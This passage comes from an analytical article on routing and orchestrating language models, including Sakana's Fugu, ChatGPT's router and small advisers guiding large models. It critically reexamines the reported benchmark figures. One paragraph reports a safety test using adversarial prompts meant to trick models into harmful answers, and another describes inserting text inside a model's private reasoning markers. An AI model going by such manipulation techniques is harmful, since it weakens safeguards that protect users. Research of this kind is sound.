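A program adds a short prompt for the role and sends it to the chosen model with the whole conversation. The small model then reads the longer conversation, and the head chooses again. This repeats until a verifier accepts the answer or five turns have passed. In one published example, a thinker split up an accounting problem about depreciation, a worker did the calculation and a verifier checked it.

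### Training by evolution

The only feedback in training is whether the final answer was right, and each of the head's parameters has a tiny effect on that. Methods that estimate the effect of every parameter separately get mostly noise. Xu and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary method, sep-CMA-ES, which treats the guide as a whole:

1. Make about 32 copies of the guide, each with small random changes to its parameters.
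2. Have each copy direct the large models in 16 complete runs, and record how often it succeeds.
3. Average the changes in the best copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and apply the result to the guide.
4. Adjust how much each parameter varies, and repeat.

Each round takes about 500 complete runs. The method also tunes a few scaling factors inside the small model, but it trains fewer than 20,000 parameters in total.

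On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the evolved guide scored 61.5%, compared with 37.4% for random search and 25.3% for REINFORCE, an older form of reinforcement learning. Training on examples labelled with the best model came close, at 59.2%, but labelling every step of a longer conversation would be very expensive. Reinforcement learning can still work for guides, as GRPO did for the Conductor, which writes text and has far more parameters to train.

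These scores come from tests that limited each large model to short answers. Without the limit, TRINITY scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 83.8% for GPT-5 alone. The test had 175 questions, so the lead is about four questions.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the roles but sent everything to one model. On four short-answer benchmarks, TRINITY averaged 70.4%, while this version averaged 66.0% with GPT-5, its best single model. However, we calculate that picking the best single model for each benchmark would have given 69.1%. Most of TRINITY's lead could therefore come from recognising the type of question. The hidden states make this easy, since a simple classifier could use them to identify every question's benchmark correctly.

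### Fugu: choosing a worker at every step

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two products that went on general sale in June. A customer sends a request to Fugu as if it were one model, and Fugu passes the request to models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The basic version, Fugu, simplifies TRINITY. Its head scores each available model but assigns no roles, so the chosen model always acts as a worker. The head needs only a hidden state from early in the process, so the guide doesn't have to generate any text before the worker starts, and the delay is small.

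Sakana AI trained it in two stages. In the first, it ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions with known answers, and averaged each worker's results. It then turned these averages into target probabilities for the guide:

target for a worker = e^(its average / τ) ÷ the sum of e^(average / τ) over all workers

The setting τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. If τ is 0.1, three workers that solve a problem in 90%, 80% and 50% of attempts get targets of 72%, 27% and 1%. The guide learns that the second worker is a reasonable choice and the third is a poor one, which it would not learn from a label that named only the best worker.

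The second stage used complete tasks, based on records from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, in which a model edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results. Sakana AI found that some models reason well but are less reliable with tools, and that others have the opposite strengths. It tuned the guide with the same evolutionary method as TRINITY, scoring it only on whether the task was finished.

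Fugu chooses a model anew at each step of such a task. In one test, GPT-5.5 hit a conflict while merging two versions of a program. Fugu then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which rechecked the work and resolved the conflict. As in a long chat, each switch loses the discount for recently processed input.

### Fugu-Ultra keeps its workers apart

Fugu-Ultra follows the Conductor. Its guide writes the same kind of workflow, and Sakana AI trained it with GRPO and the same rewards.

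The main addition controls which tool calls each worker can see. When several models work on the same files, the later ones tend to follow the path of the first, so a second opinion adds little. Sakana AI calls this problem orchestration collapse. Fugu-Ultra therefore gives each worker a separate record of its own tool calls. Within a workflow, a worker sees another's result only if the guide has put it on that worker's access list. When the user sends another message, a new workflow begins, and its workers can see all the tool calls from earlier workflows, so they don't have to search the same files again.

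Having a second model start from scratch helped in one software repair. Claude Opus 4.8 traced a login error through the server's code and reached a dead end. Fugu-Ultra then asked GPT-5.5 to examine the problem afresh, and GPT-5.5 found that the fault was in the user's program, not the server. Opus wrote the repair.

The technical report doesn't disclose the size of either guide, only that both started from existing language models. TRINITY's guide had 0.6 billion parameters and the Conductor's had 7 billion, but the commercial versions could be larger. Fugu's results are therefore evidence about trained guides, but they may not be evidence about small ones.

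### What Fugu's scores show

The table gives the scores from the technical report alongside the best of the three named workers on each test.

| Accuracy (%) | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
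| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus and GPT-5.5) |
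| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |
| Average (our calculation) | 74.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

Fugu-Ultra beat its best worker on seven of the eleven tests, tied on one and lost on three. It won most clearly in programming and command-line work, by 2.4 to 4.7 points. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.2 points, or about five questions out of 2,500, too few to be meaningful. A customer who sent each kind of task to the single model that did best on it would have averaged 1.5 points less than Fugu-Ultra and 0.9 points more than plain Fugu.

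A router can do worse than using a single model every time. On SWE-Bench Pro, plain Fugu scored 59.0%, 10.2 points below Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models it could choose. Its score was close to GPT-5.5's 58.6%, as we would expect if it had sent most of the steps to GPT-5.5, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

The comparisons are also uneven. Sakana AI ran its own models but took most of the scores for other models from their developers or from public leaderboards, so differences in test conditions may favour either side. It also fixed the grading on two tests, changing the LiveCodeBench software so that valid programs would not fail for a technical reason and updating old software packages that made some correct SciCode answers fail. Both fixes are sensible, but if the runs behind the other models' scores lacked them, Fugu had an advantage.

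In another test, AutoResearch, a system has about 14 hours to improve the training of a small language model by running 123 experiments. The score measures how well the small model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 over three runs and the next best model averaged 0.9781. The gap of 0.0007 is smaller than either system's standard deviation between runs (0.0019 and 0.0011), so three runs aren't enough to tell which is better.

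Fugu-Ultra had a larger lead in writing a program to find the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. Its program scored 0.776 out of 1 on 25 letters, against 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for plain Fugu. Sakana AI hid the names of the rival models in these demonstrations, so a customer can't tell whether the closest rival was cheap or expensive.

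All of these figures come from the seller, and the table leaves out what each task cost. The missing costs matter most for Fugu-Ultra, which can run five workers for one request. If it costs several times as much as Claude Opus 4.8, a fair comparison would give Opus several attempts or let it check its own work.

### Fugu Max and Ultra v2

Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) describes two versions the company added in September 2026. Fugu Max, the economical one, can choose from more models than the other versions, including many open-weight ones. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Sakana AI puts the output price 40–60% below those of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. It also says that Max had the best score among similarly priced models on six benchmarks, one of which, SWEFish, is Sakana AI's own internal test. As the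 earlier price comparisons showed, a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task.

Fugu Ultra v2 gives better evidence that combining models can work. It had no access to three strong models, Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so it couldn't succeed by passing work to them. It still scored best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks, again including SWEFish. On Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data, it scored 48.3, against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5.

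These comparisons are already out of date. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and other sellers now compare their products with Opus 5.5 instead of Opus 5. Sakana AI can add new models to the pool, but the guide's training reflects the strengths of the old ones, so each change needs new tests.

Buyers also need to consider where their data goes, because one request may pass through several companies. According to Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*, customers can exclude particular providers. Sakana AI does not yet sell Fugu in the European Union because it is still working to comply with data protection law and other EU rules.

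### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI brought routing to many more people in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A router sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length. The choice depended on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer needed tools, and whether the user had explicitly asked the model to think hard.

Many users disliked the change. OpenAI had also removed older models from the menu, including GPT-4o, which some people preferred. The switching failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and let users choose between the fast and reasoning modes. In December 2025 it withdrew automatic switching for people on the free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan. They got the fast model by default and could still select the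 reasoning model by hand.

A router inside a subscription creates a conflict of interest. The customer pays the same whichever model answers, so the customer would set λ, the weight on cost, to almost zero. OpenAI pays for the computing, so it has a reason to set λ higher. Businesses that pay by the token don't have this conflict, because they both pay for the answer and use it.

### What sellers of routers report

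Routers for businesses spread quickly after GPT-5, according to 潘's article *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article draws partly on reporting by The Information, but the savings it quotes come from the companies themselves, including Palantir, which sells a tool called Evolve; its customer McCarthy Building, a construction company; and Cognition, which makes a coding assistant.

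Other sellers publish their own figures. Cloudflare, which runs a large web traffic network, introduced its router in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports the company's benchmark result. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports results from tests and real use. TrueFoundry and Ramp advertise similar products.

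| Product | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Auto Router | A third of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, success rate ten points lower | Seller |
| LiteLLM Auto Router, benchmark | 74.5% cheaper, 87.3% of the strongest model's quality | Seller |
| LiteLLM Auto Router, real use | 51.1% cheaper over four months | Seller |
| Ramp Router | 40% cheaper on average | Seller |
| Cognition's router | 35% cheaper than Claude Fable 5, same score on a coding test | Seller |
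| Palantir Evolve | 97% cheaper in one case | Seller |
| Palantir Evolve at McCarthy | 60% fewer tokens than a year earlier | Customer |

Some of these savings have little to do with routing. Palantir's 97% came from replacing GPT-5.1 with the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano for one job, which a customer could do without a router. Evolve also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests, which may account for part of McCarthy's 60%. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes how the company combined routing with reuse of recently processed input to achieve the 68% cut, after the cost of each run of its own code reviewer had doubled.

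If "87.3% of quality" refers to accuracy and the strongest model gets 80% of answers right, the router gets about 70% right, the same ten-point loss as in Cloudflare's benchmark. In real use, LiteLLM saved $12,249 on 272,876 requests from more than 450 people, or about $7 per person per month. A single serious mistake per person could cost more than the saving.

Cloudflare's result allows a more exact calculation. Suppose a task costs 30 cents with Claude Opus 5.5 and 10 cents with the router. Over 100 tasks, the router saves $20 and causes ten more failures, so it is worth using only if finding and correcting a failure costs less than $2. That may be true when a program can check the result and try again, but paying a lawyer or an engineer to find the mistake will cost far more.

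Comparing a router with the most expensive model also doesn't show whether it beats a random mix of models. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* tests this, which makes it more useful than most sellers' tests. It compared two of the company's routers with a control that cost the same but assigned models at random. Both routers chose among three Gemini models and saved about 58%. The router that looks at the meaning of a request matched the correct answer on 82 of 90 questions, significantly better than the control. The other router, which scores complexity by fixed rules, matched 71 of 90, which was not significantly better than the control.

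Some developers use a cheap language model as the router. 潘 describes how Hunter Bown of Arcee AI gives DeepSeek V4 Flash a list of models and asks which is best for a prompt. In the same article, Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the router company Martian, warns that even sophisticated routers with high benchmark scores may do less well in practice, partly because it is hard to tell from the first prompt which model will do best.

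### Savings shrink in long jobs

Long jobs are difficult for routers because the text of a step may not show how important it is. A developer might tell a coding assistant at the start that a program handles payments, then 40 steps later type "now run the update", which looks trivial on its own. Cloudflare's classifier scores a request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on earlier context, but InfoQ reports that practitioners doubt whether the router will still detect high stakes late in a long session.

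TrueFoundry's router assesses every message and can move a conversation up to a stronger model, but never back down. This protects the payments job if the first message triggers the stronger model, but it also means one hard question makes every later message more expensive.

Safely moving work back down to a cheaper model is harder than it sounds. At a small company called Workloft, Alfred and Bob (2026) tested a program that had an expensive model plan a job and a cheaper one carry it out (*The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*). The program switched to the cheaper model when planning seemed complete, and switched back if that model met an error, a new file or a step that needed long reasoning.

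They applied these rules to the records of 20 real jobs, which had cost $109 with Claude Opus 4.8. The safe version would have saved only 2.5–3.6%, or about $3 to $4. Letting the cheap model do everything after the first handover would have saved 43–62%, but 38% of those steps showed signs of being hard, and every job had a hard step well after the handover. The test did not run the cheap model, so it did not show how many of the hard steps that model could have handled. The company decided not to adopt the method.

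### Adapting the instructions as well

A cheap model may also fail because its instructions suit another model. Nambiar describes an experiment on a banking benchmark in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (O'Reilly, December 2026). He adapted the instructions to each model's failures and, in one configuration, sent difficult cases to a larger model. He measured success on held-out tasks under three budgets.

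The 7% in the title includes the cost of running the models but not the developer's time. A company that spends $1,000 a month on a frontier model would save $930 a month with the method. If a developer spent two weeks on it, at an assumed cost of $8,000, the company would need almost nine months to recover that cost, and a new model might require new instructions before then. A company that spends $100,000 a month would recover it in less than three days.

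The method also depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. In a benchmark, every task has a known correct result. A real bank can automatically check whether a transfer reached the right account, but it can't as easily check whether a customer received good advice about a loan.

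## Can a small model's reasoning or advice improve a large model's answer?

Routers and orchestrators decide which models work on a question. A small model can also contribute to the answer itself by writing reasoning or advice that the large model reads before it replies.

A small model's reasoning or advice could help a large model by doing some of the work the large model would otherwise have to do, or by supplying information it lacks, such as how a particular company handles refunds. Supplying missing information has brought larger gains so far.

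### A very small model writes the reasoning

*Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests a method called LM-Guided Chain-of-Thought. A FLAN-T5 model with 80 million parameters writes a rationale for each question, and a FLAN-T5 model with 11 billion parameters reads the rationale and answers the question.

Answering the questions requires facts from more than one paragraph. For example, one asks for the spouse of the composer of a certain song. The model has to work out that Harry Ruby composed the song and that he married Eileen Percy.

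The small model learned to write rationales in two stages, starting with distillation. The researchers gave the large model 30,000 questions and told it to think step by step before answering. They threw out the examples in which it answered wrongly or gave no reasoning first, and fine-tuned the small model on the remaining 23,000 rationales.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with two rewards. One reward scored the rationale on eight qualities:

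- factuality and relevance, measured by how many words the rationale shares with the paragraphs and with the question
- logicality, consistency and coherence, meaning that the reasoning is enough to reach the answer, doesn't contradict itself and contains nothing redundant
- fluency, naturalness and readability

In one of the researchers' examples, a rationale describes Ruby's life and marriage but fails on logicality because it doesn't say that he composed the song. Three researchers labelled 100 rationales by hand, with moderate agreement, and used 90 of them to train two simple classifiers to score the last six qualities automatically. On the ten held out for checking, one classifier was right eight times and the other nine, so the scores were rough.

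The other reward, the task reward, was 1 if the large model's answer after reading the rationale shared enough words with the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows how often the large model's answer matched the correct one exactly on two sets of questions:

| Exact match (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Large model answers directly | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Large model writes its own rationale first | 48.3 | 40.0 |
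| Same, with ten samples and a vote | 50.3 | 47.1 |
| Small model writes the rationale, after distillation | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| Same, with ten samples and a vote | 51.3 | 52.4 |
| Small model, after reinforcement learning with both rewards | 50.8 | 50.3 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the large model scored 10.6 percentage points higher with the small model's rationales than with its own. This is mainly because its own rationales were poor, often repeating sentences from the paragraphs without reaching an answer. With the small model's rationales, the large model scored only 0.6 points higher than when it answered directly, a gain of 12 questions out of 2,000. Taking the most common answer from ten samples raised the gain to 2.4 points.

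Direct answering scored exactly 50% because Lee and colleagues built each test set from 1,000 questions that the large model had answered correctly without a rationale and 1,000 that it had got wrong. They report only the combined score on this mix, so it is hard to tell how the method would do on ordinary questions. Suppose the rationales led the large model to keep 85% of its right answers and correct 16% of its wrong ones. It would score 50.5% on this test. The same rationales would lower its accuracy to about 64% on a set where it normally gets 70% right, and raise it to about 37% on a set where it normally gets 30% right.

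The small model also had little of its own to add, since it had learned its rationales from the large one. In part, the system filters out the large model's bad reasoning.

The quality scores were a poor guide to which rationales would help the large model. When the researchers generated several rationales and gave the large model the best-rated one, exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 50.1%, compared with 50.7% for the same small model without this selection. A rationale can be logical and easy to read without leading this particular large model to the right answer.

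### Borrowed reasoning as a way to save time

Newer large models write good rationales of their own, but this takes time and money. A model reads a long text much faster than it writes one, so it might be quicker for a small model to write the rationale and a large one to read it.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, tried this with two models that answer questions about images, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The large model had to answer in a word or phrase, either immediately or after reading the small model's reasoning. Neither model had any extra training for this. The table also shows how well the large model did with its own reasoning:

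| Score (%) | Large model, brief answer | Brief answer after the small model's reasoning | Large model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 55.6 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | 87.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 67.6 | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| ChartQA | 84.7 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.7 |

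The MMMU result is good evidence that a weaker model's reasoning can help a stronger one. The small model scored 47.9% with its reasoning and the large model scored 55.6% without any, but reading the small model's reasoning raised the large model's score by 7.3 points. The gains on the other tests were small or zero, and the large model's own reasoning was better every time.

Using the small model's reasoning didn't always save time, either. On the researchers' hardware, the small model wrote about 62 tokens a second and the large one about 47. On MMMU, the small model wrote more, averaging 2,019 tokens per question against the large model's 1,549, so both took about 33 seconds. On ChartQA, the small model wrote slightly less than the large one and took about 4 seconds instead of 6.

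Dong and colleagues saved more time by skipping the reasoning when it seemed unnecessary. In their full system, both models first give a brief answer, and if the answers match, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise the small model reasons and answers again. If its new answer still differs from the large model's, the large model reads the reasoning and decides. On ChartQA, the two models agreed immediately on 72% of questions, and the system scored slightly higher than the large model did with its own reasoning and ran 2.4 times as fast. On MMMU, they agreed immediately on 55%, and the system scored 62.0%, a little less than when the large model read the reasoning for every question. The system can't catch errors when both models give the same wrong answer.

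The researchers also offer a mathematical argument that a large model can ignore mistakes in the reasoning it reads. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and averages their internal representations using these weights. They compare the average from the large model's own reasoning with the average from the small model's. The difference between the two is at most:

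difference on the most heavily weighted tokens + 4 × (1 − δ) × c

Here δ is the share of the total weight that these tokens receive, and c is the maximum length of a token's representation. If the important tokens in both texts are similar, the rest can change the result by at most the second term.

But this guarantee is weak. With δ at 0.8, the value the researchers use, the second term is 0.8 × c, which is already 40% of the largest possible difference between two such averages, 2 × c. The argument also assumes that the small model got the important parts right. In practice, it is useful for shortening the text. On POPE, the large model did as well when it read only the most heavily weighted third of the small model's reasoning as when it read all of it.

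### Putting notes into a reasoning model's thoughts

Reasoning models often write far more than an easy question needs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Manipulation*, used a small model to shorten a large model's reasoning. The small model listed the key points for solving a problem, without calculations or a final answer. The researchers placed this list between the markers that open and close the large model's private reasoning, as if it had already done its thinking. If the small model couldn't solve a problem, it was supposed to return a stop signal, and the large model then reasoned as usual.

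Of the large models tested, QwQ-32B learned to reason by reinforcement learning, while the others learned by imitating the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The notes came from a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Large model and test | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with notes | Tokens alone | Tokens with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K (school maths) | 95.3% | 94.0% | 1,791 | 1,075 |
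| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 (competition maths) | 88.5% | 86.0% | 4,537 | 3,526 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 13,661 | 13,101 |
| QwQ-32B, LiveBench coding | 66.7% | 62.2% | 6,840 | 4,409 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 32B, LiveBench coding | 60.2% | 41.7% | 6,777 | 528 |

On school maths, the notes averaged only 52 tokens and shortened QwQ's output by 40%, while lowering its score by 1.3 points. The researchers say in their summary that QwQ kept its original performance on coding with about 30% fewer tokens, but in their detailed results it lost 4.5 points with the 7-billion-parameter model's notes and between 1.1 and 5.8 points with notes from other models.

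The notes did much more damage to the models that had learned by imitation. These models almost always stopped reasoning at the closing marker, however sparse the notes were. QwQ often resumed reasoning when the notes weren't enough, especially on harder problems. A guide's reasoning is therefore safer to give to a worker that can resume reasoning when the notes are insufficient.

A stronger model didn't write better notes. Notes from Qwen-Max, a large commercial model, lowered QwQ's accuracy on AIME from 70% to 60%. Liu and colleagues think Qwen-Max's longer, more specific notes contained mistakes or led QwQ in a direction that didn't suit it. The smallest note-writing model, with 3 billion parameters, gave up on most problems, so it did little harm and saved little.

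They also tested whether the notes affect safety, using more than 2,000 prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. On its own, QwQ scored 66.3 out of 100 for safety, and with notes from the 7-billion-parameter model it scored 66.5. Notes from a larger model, Qwen-Plus, raised the score to 77.9, and leaving the space between the markers empty raised it to 95.6. The amount of reasoning seems to have mattered more than what the notes contained.

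The method works only when the developer can edit the text inside the markers. Liu and colleagues could not do this through the commercial services, so they tested only models they could run themselves.

### From keywords to plans

Other researchers used the small model to tell the large one what kind of answer to give. In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained small models with 220 million and 750 million parameters to write short hints for ChatGPT and other OpenAI models. For a news article, the hint was a list of keywords that the summary should mention. When the small models were trained on up to 4,000 articles, their keywords raised ChatGPT's scores for overlap with human-written summaries by one or two points.

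The hints helped much more in conversations about bookings. The guide wrote a short code for what the assistant should do next, such as telling the customer which hotels are available and asking which area they prefer. ChatGPT then wrote the reply. With a guide trained on only 80 example conversations, ChatGPT gave the customer everything they asked for in 82.2% of conversations, up from 44.1%.

The guide first learned from labelled examples, which raised the rate to 66.5%. Reinforcement learning then added the rest of the gain by rewarding hints that made ChatGPT's reply more like the reference reply. The labels showed what a good assistant had done, but they weren't necessarily the best hints for ChatGPT.

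*Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), called Matryoshka Pilot in the 2025 version, moved from short hints to whole plans. A small model with 8 billion parameters breaks a maths problem into parts, plans a household task in a simulated home, or summarises a user's history so that the large model can tailor its answer to that person.

The guide first learned to imitate examples written by GPT-4. It then wrote many pieces of guidance for each task, and the researchers sorted each piece by whether the large model succeeded with it. They trained the guide to make successful guidance more likely than unsuccessful guidance, then repeated the process with the improved guide.

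In the simulated home, with GPT-3.5 carrying out the plans, the system completed 81.3% of 134 tasks before training and 95.5% after it. The best competing method completed 88.1%. Most of the improvement came early, and the second round of repeated training led to only one more completed task.

The repeated training helped less on school maths. GPT-3.5 solved 89.6% of GSM8K problems with guidance produced before the training and 91.1% with guidance produced after it. The stronger GPT-4o mini scored 95.4% before and 95.6% after.

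### How Advisor Models work

Hints and plans like these have a fixed form for each kind of task, and both methods started with labelled examples or text from a stronger model. Advisor Models (Asawa et al., ICML 2026) drops these requirements. Its adviser can write advice in any form and learns only from the worker's scores.

Asawa and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- In the two-step design, the adviser reads the task and writes advice, and the worker answers with both in its prompt.
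- In the three-step design, the worker makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it, and the worker revises its answer.
- In the multi-turn design, for long jobs, the adviser sees what the worker has done every few steps and writes new advice.

The three-step design makes the adviser's job easier, because finding a mistake is often simpler than predicting one. It worked better than the two-step design on tax questions, but the worker has to write its answer twice. At the invented prices in the earlier cost example, a request that costs 5.5 cents with the worker alone would cost about 12.3 cents.

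The researchers also tried letting the worker decide when to ask for advice. It rarely asked, even though it might have benefited.

Training uses GRPO, and the worker answers once per piece of advice. Its answers vary by chance, so good advice sometimes gets a bad score. The researchers considered averaging several answers to each piece of advice, but that would have required several times as many calls to the worker.

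Training an adviser on 200 tasks, with eight pieces of advice per task and 20 passes through the data, requires the worker to answer 32,000 times. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model as the worker, so they used cheap workers for training. They then tested whether the trained adviser could also help an expensive worker.

### Taxes, a rare language and software repairs

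They tested the method on three kinds of specialised work, using small open-weight models as advisers:

- Tax: the worker gets a person's financial details and the full filing instructions, and calculates how much the person owes or is due back. There were 75 training cases and 25 test cases, all from the easiest level.
- Translation: the worker translates from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. It gets translations of similar phrases to help. The score measures how closely its translation matches a reference, and a human expert scored 51.6.
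- Software repairs: the worker fixes faults in a small Python library. The adviser's reward is zero if the repair fails and between 0.5 and 1 if it succeeds, with more for using fewer steps. A repair in 10 steps earns 0.875, and one in 30 steps earns 0.625.

| Task and worker | Worker alone | With untrained adviser | With trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini (correct) | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
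| Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (score) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Repairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash (average steps) | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Repairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash (solved) | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |

The untrained adviser had no effect on translation and made the other two tasks worse, so the gains came from the training. Its result on the tax task also shows that the gain there didn't come only from giving the worker a second attempt. GEPA, a comparison method that searches for one improved prompt to use for every question, scored 58.4% on tax and 33.0 on Kalamang translation, no better than the worker alone on either.

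For software repairs, training made the adviser's guidance brief and practical. When asked about a wrong value in one part of the library, the adviser before training wrote a long list of steps with a proposed fix. After training, it told the worker to search the code for the name of the faulty property and gave the exact command.

### Does advice for a cheap model help an expensive one?

Next, Asawa and colleagues gave the trained advisers new workers without training them any further:

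| Task | New worker | Alone | With trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax (correct) | GPT-5 | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Tax (correct) | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang (score) | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang (score) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Repairs (average steps) | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Repairs (average steps) | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The advice helped every new worker model, including those from other companies. For software repairs, the number of tasks solved stayed about the same. The advice is in ordinary English, so it isn't surprising that another model can follow it.

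But a model with an adviser can still do worse than a different model without one. GPT-5 did surprisingly badly on the tax questions, and even with an adviser it was less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini alone. The researchers can't explain this. GPT-5.2 with the adviser gave the best result, although it was still wrong for about one taxpayer in seven.

On Kalamang, GPT-4o mini with an adviser scored 45.8, almost the same as GPT-5 alone. The adviser raised GPT-5's own score by only 1.6 points, because GPT-5 already had much of the knowledge the adviser was trained to supply.

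### How reliable are the headline figures?

The tax results rest on only 25 test cases. The scores are all multiples of 0.8%, which suggests the researchers ran each case five times and averaged the results. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having so few taxpayers. The 12-point gain for GPT-4.1 mini equals three more cases out of 25. The gain for GPT-5 equals between five and six cases, and the gain for GPT-5.2 between four and five.

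The paper's abstract and conclusion also give very different figures for the tax gain. The abstract gives a 71% improvement for GPT-5 with the adviser, which is the relative rise from 31.2% to 53.6%. The conclusion gives 27.4%, which matches the relative rise for GPT-5.2, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The gains are much closer in percentage points, at 22.4 for GPT-5 and 18.4 for GPT-5.2.

Another figure in the abstract seems to be wrong. The abstract reports that the adviser cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps on software repairs by 24.6%, but the fall from 31.7 to 26.3 steps is about 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's steps fell by 24.6%, from 19.1 to 14.4, so the abstract probably attributes the cheaper model's result to the stronger one. The reduction for Gemini 3 Pro is still useful, but it comes from 49 test problems in one software library. An adviser that has learned that library may not do as well with another.

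### Learning what a user likes

Asawa and colleagues also gave the adviser information that no worker could have. In one test, each invented user prefers reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. The prompt names the user but not the preferred length, so the adviser has to learn it from the scores. A review of exactly the preferred length scores 1, and the score falls as the review gets longer or shorter than that.

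One user, Matei, likes ten-word reviews. For a review of *Frankenstein*, the untrained adviser described him as enjoying detail and suggested 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words. With trained advice, GPT-4o mini scored an average of 0.94 out of 1. In similar tests, it matched the user's preferred reading level 99.6% of the time and scored 0.948 for writing maths solutions in the style each student liked.

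The methods that search for one fixed prompt did little better than leaving the prompt unchanged. Even a prompt listing every user's preference did worse than the adviser, which gave the worker only the relevant one. With 100 users, the worker scored 0.62 without the list, 0.63 with it, and 0.85 with the adviser.

This result is a weaker test of advice than it looks, because a simple program could store each user's preferred length after a few reviews and add it to the prompt. Training an adviser makes more sense when a preference is hard to express as a number or depends on the kind of request.

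### What the successful guides have in common

In the clearest successes, the worker lacked something that the guide could learn from examples. For the reviews, this was a fact about the user, and for the booking conversations, it was the order in which a good assistant does things. On tax, the worker already had all the rules, so the guide probably learned which mistakes the worker tends to make when applying them.

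The training examples also had to resemble the later tasks, so that what the guide learned would apply to them. This may be why maths benefits less. Asawa and colleagues trained an adviser for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500 and found no significant improvement. They conclude that GPT-4o mini already knew everything the adviser could have learned.

The result was different for school maths with an older worker. On GSM8K, Lingam and colleagues raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 70.9% to 73.5% with an untrained guide and to 93.6% with a trained one. A judge model checked that the guide's strategies didn't contain the final answer, so the guide wasn't simply solving the problems for Haiku. But Haiku had much more room to improve than GPT-4o mini, which got 91–94% of the same problems right without a guide in the Matryoshka tests. Three worked examples in the prompt were enough to raise Haiku's score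 to 76.0%.

The successful guides also learned from what the worker did with their text. Lee and colleagues' quality scores favored rationales that looked good to people, and choosing the highest-scoring ones didn't help. Training on the worker's results changed the tax adviser's effect from a 12.8-point loss to a 12-point gain. Such training requires a reliable way to score answers, which exists for tax calculations and software that can be tested but not for most business advice.

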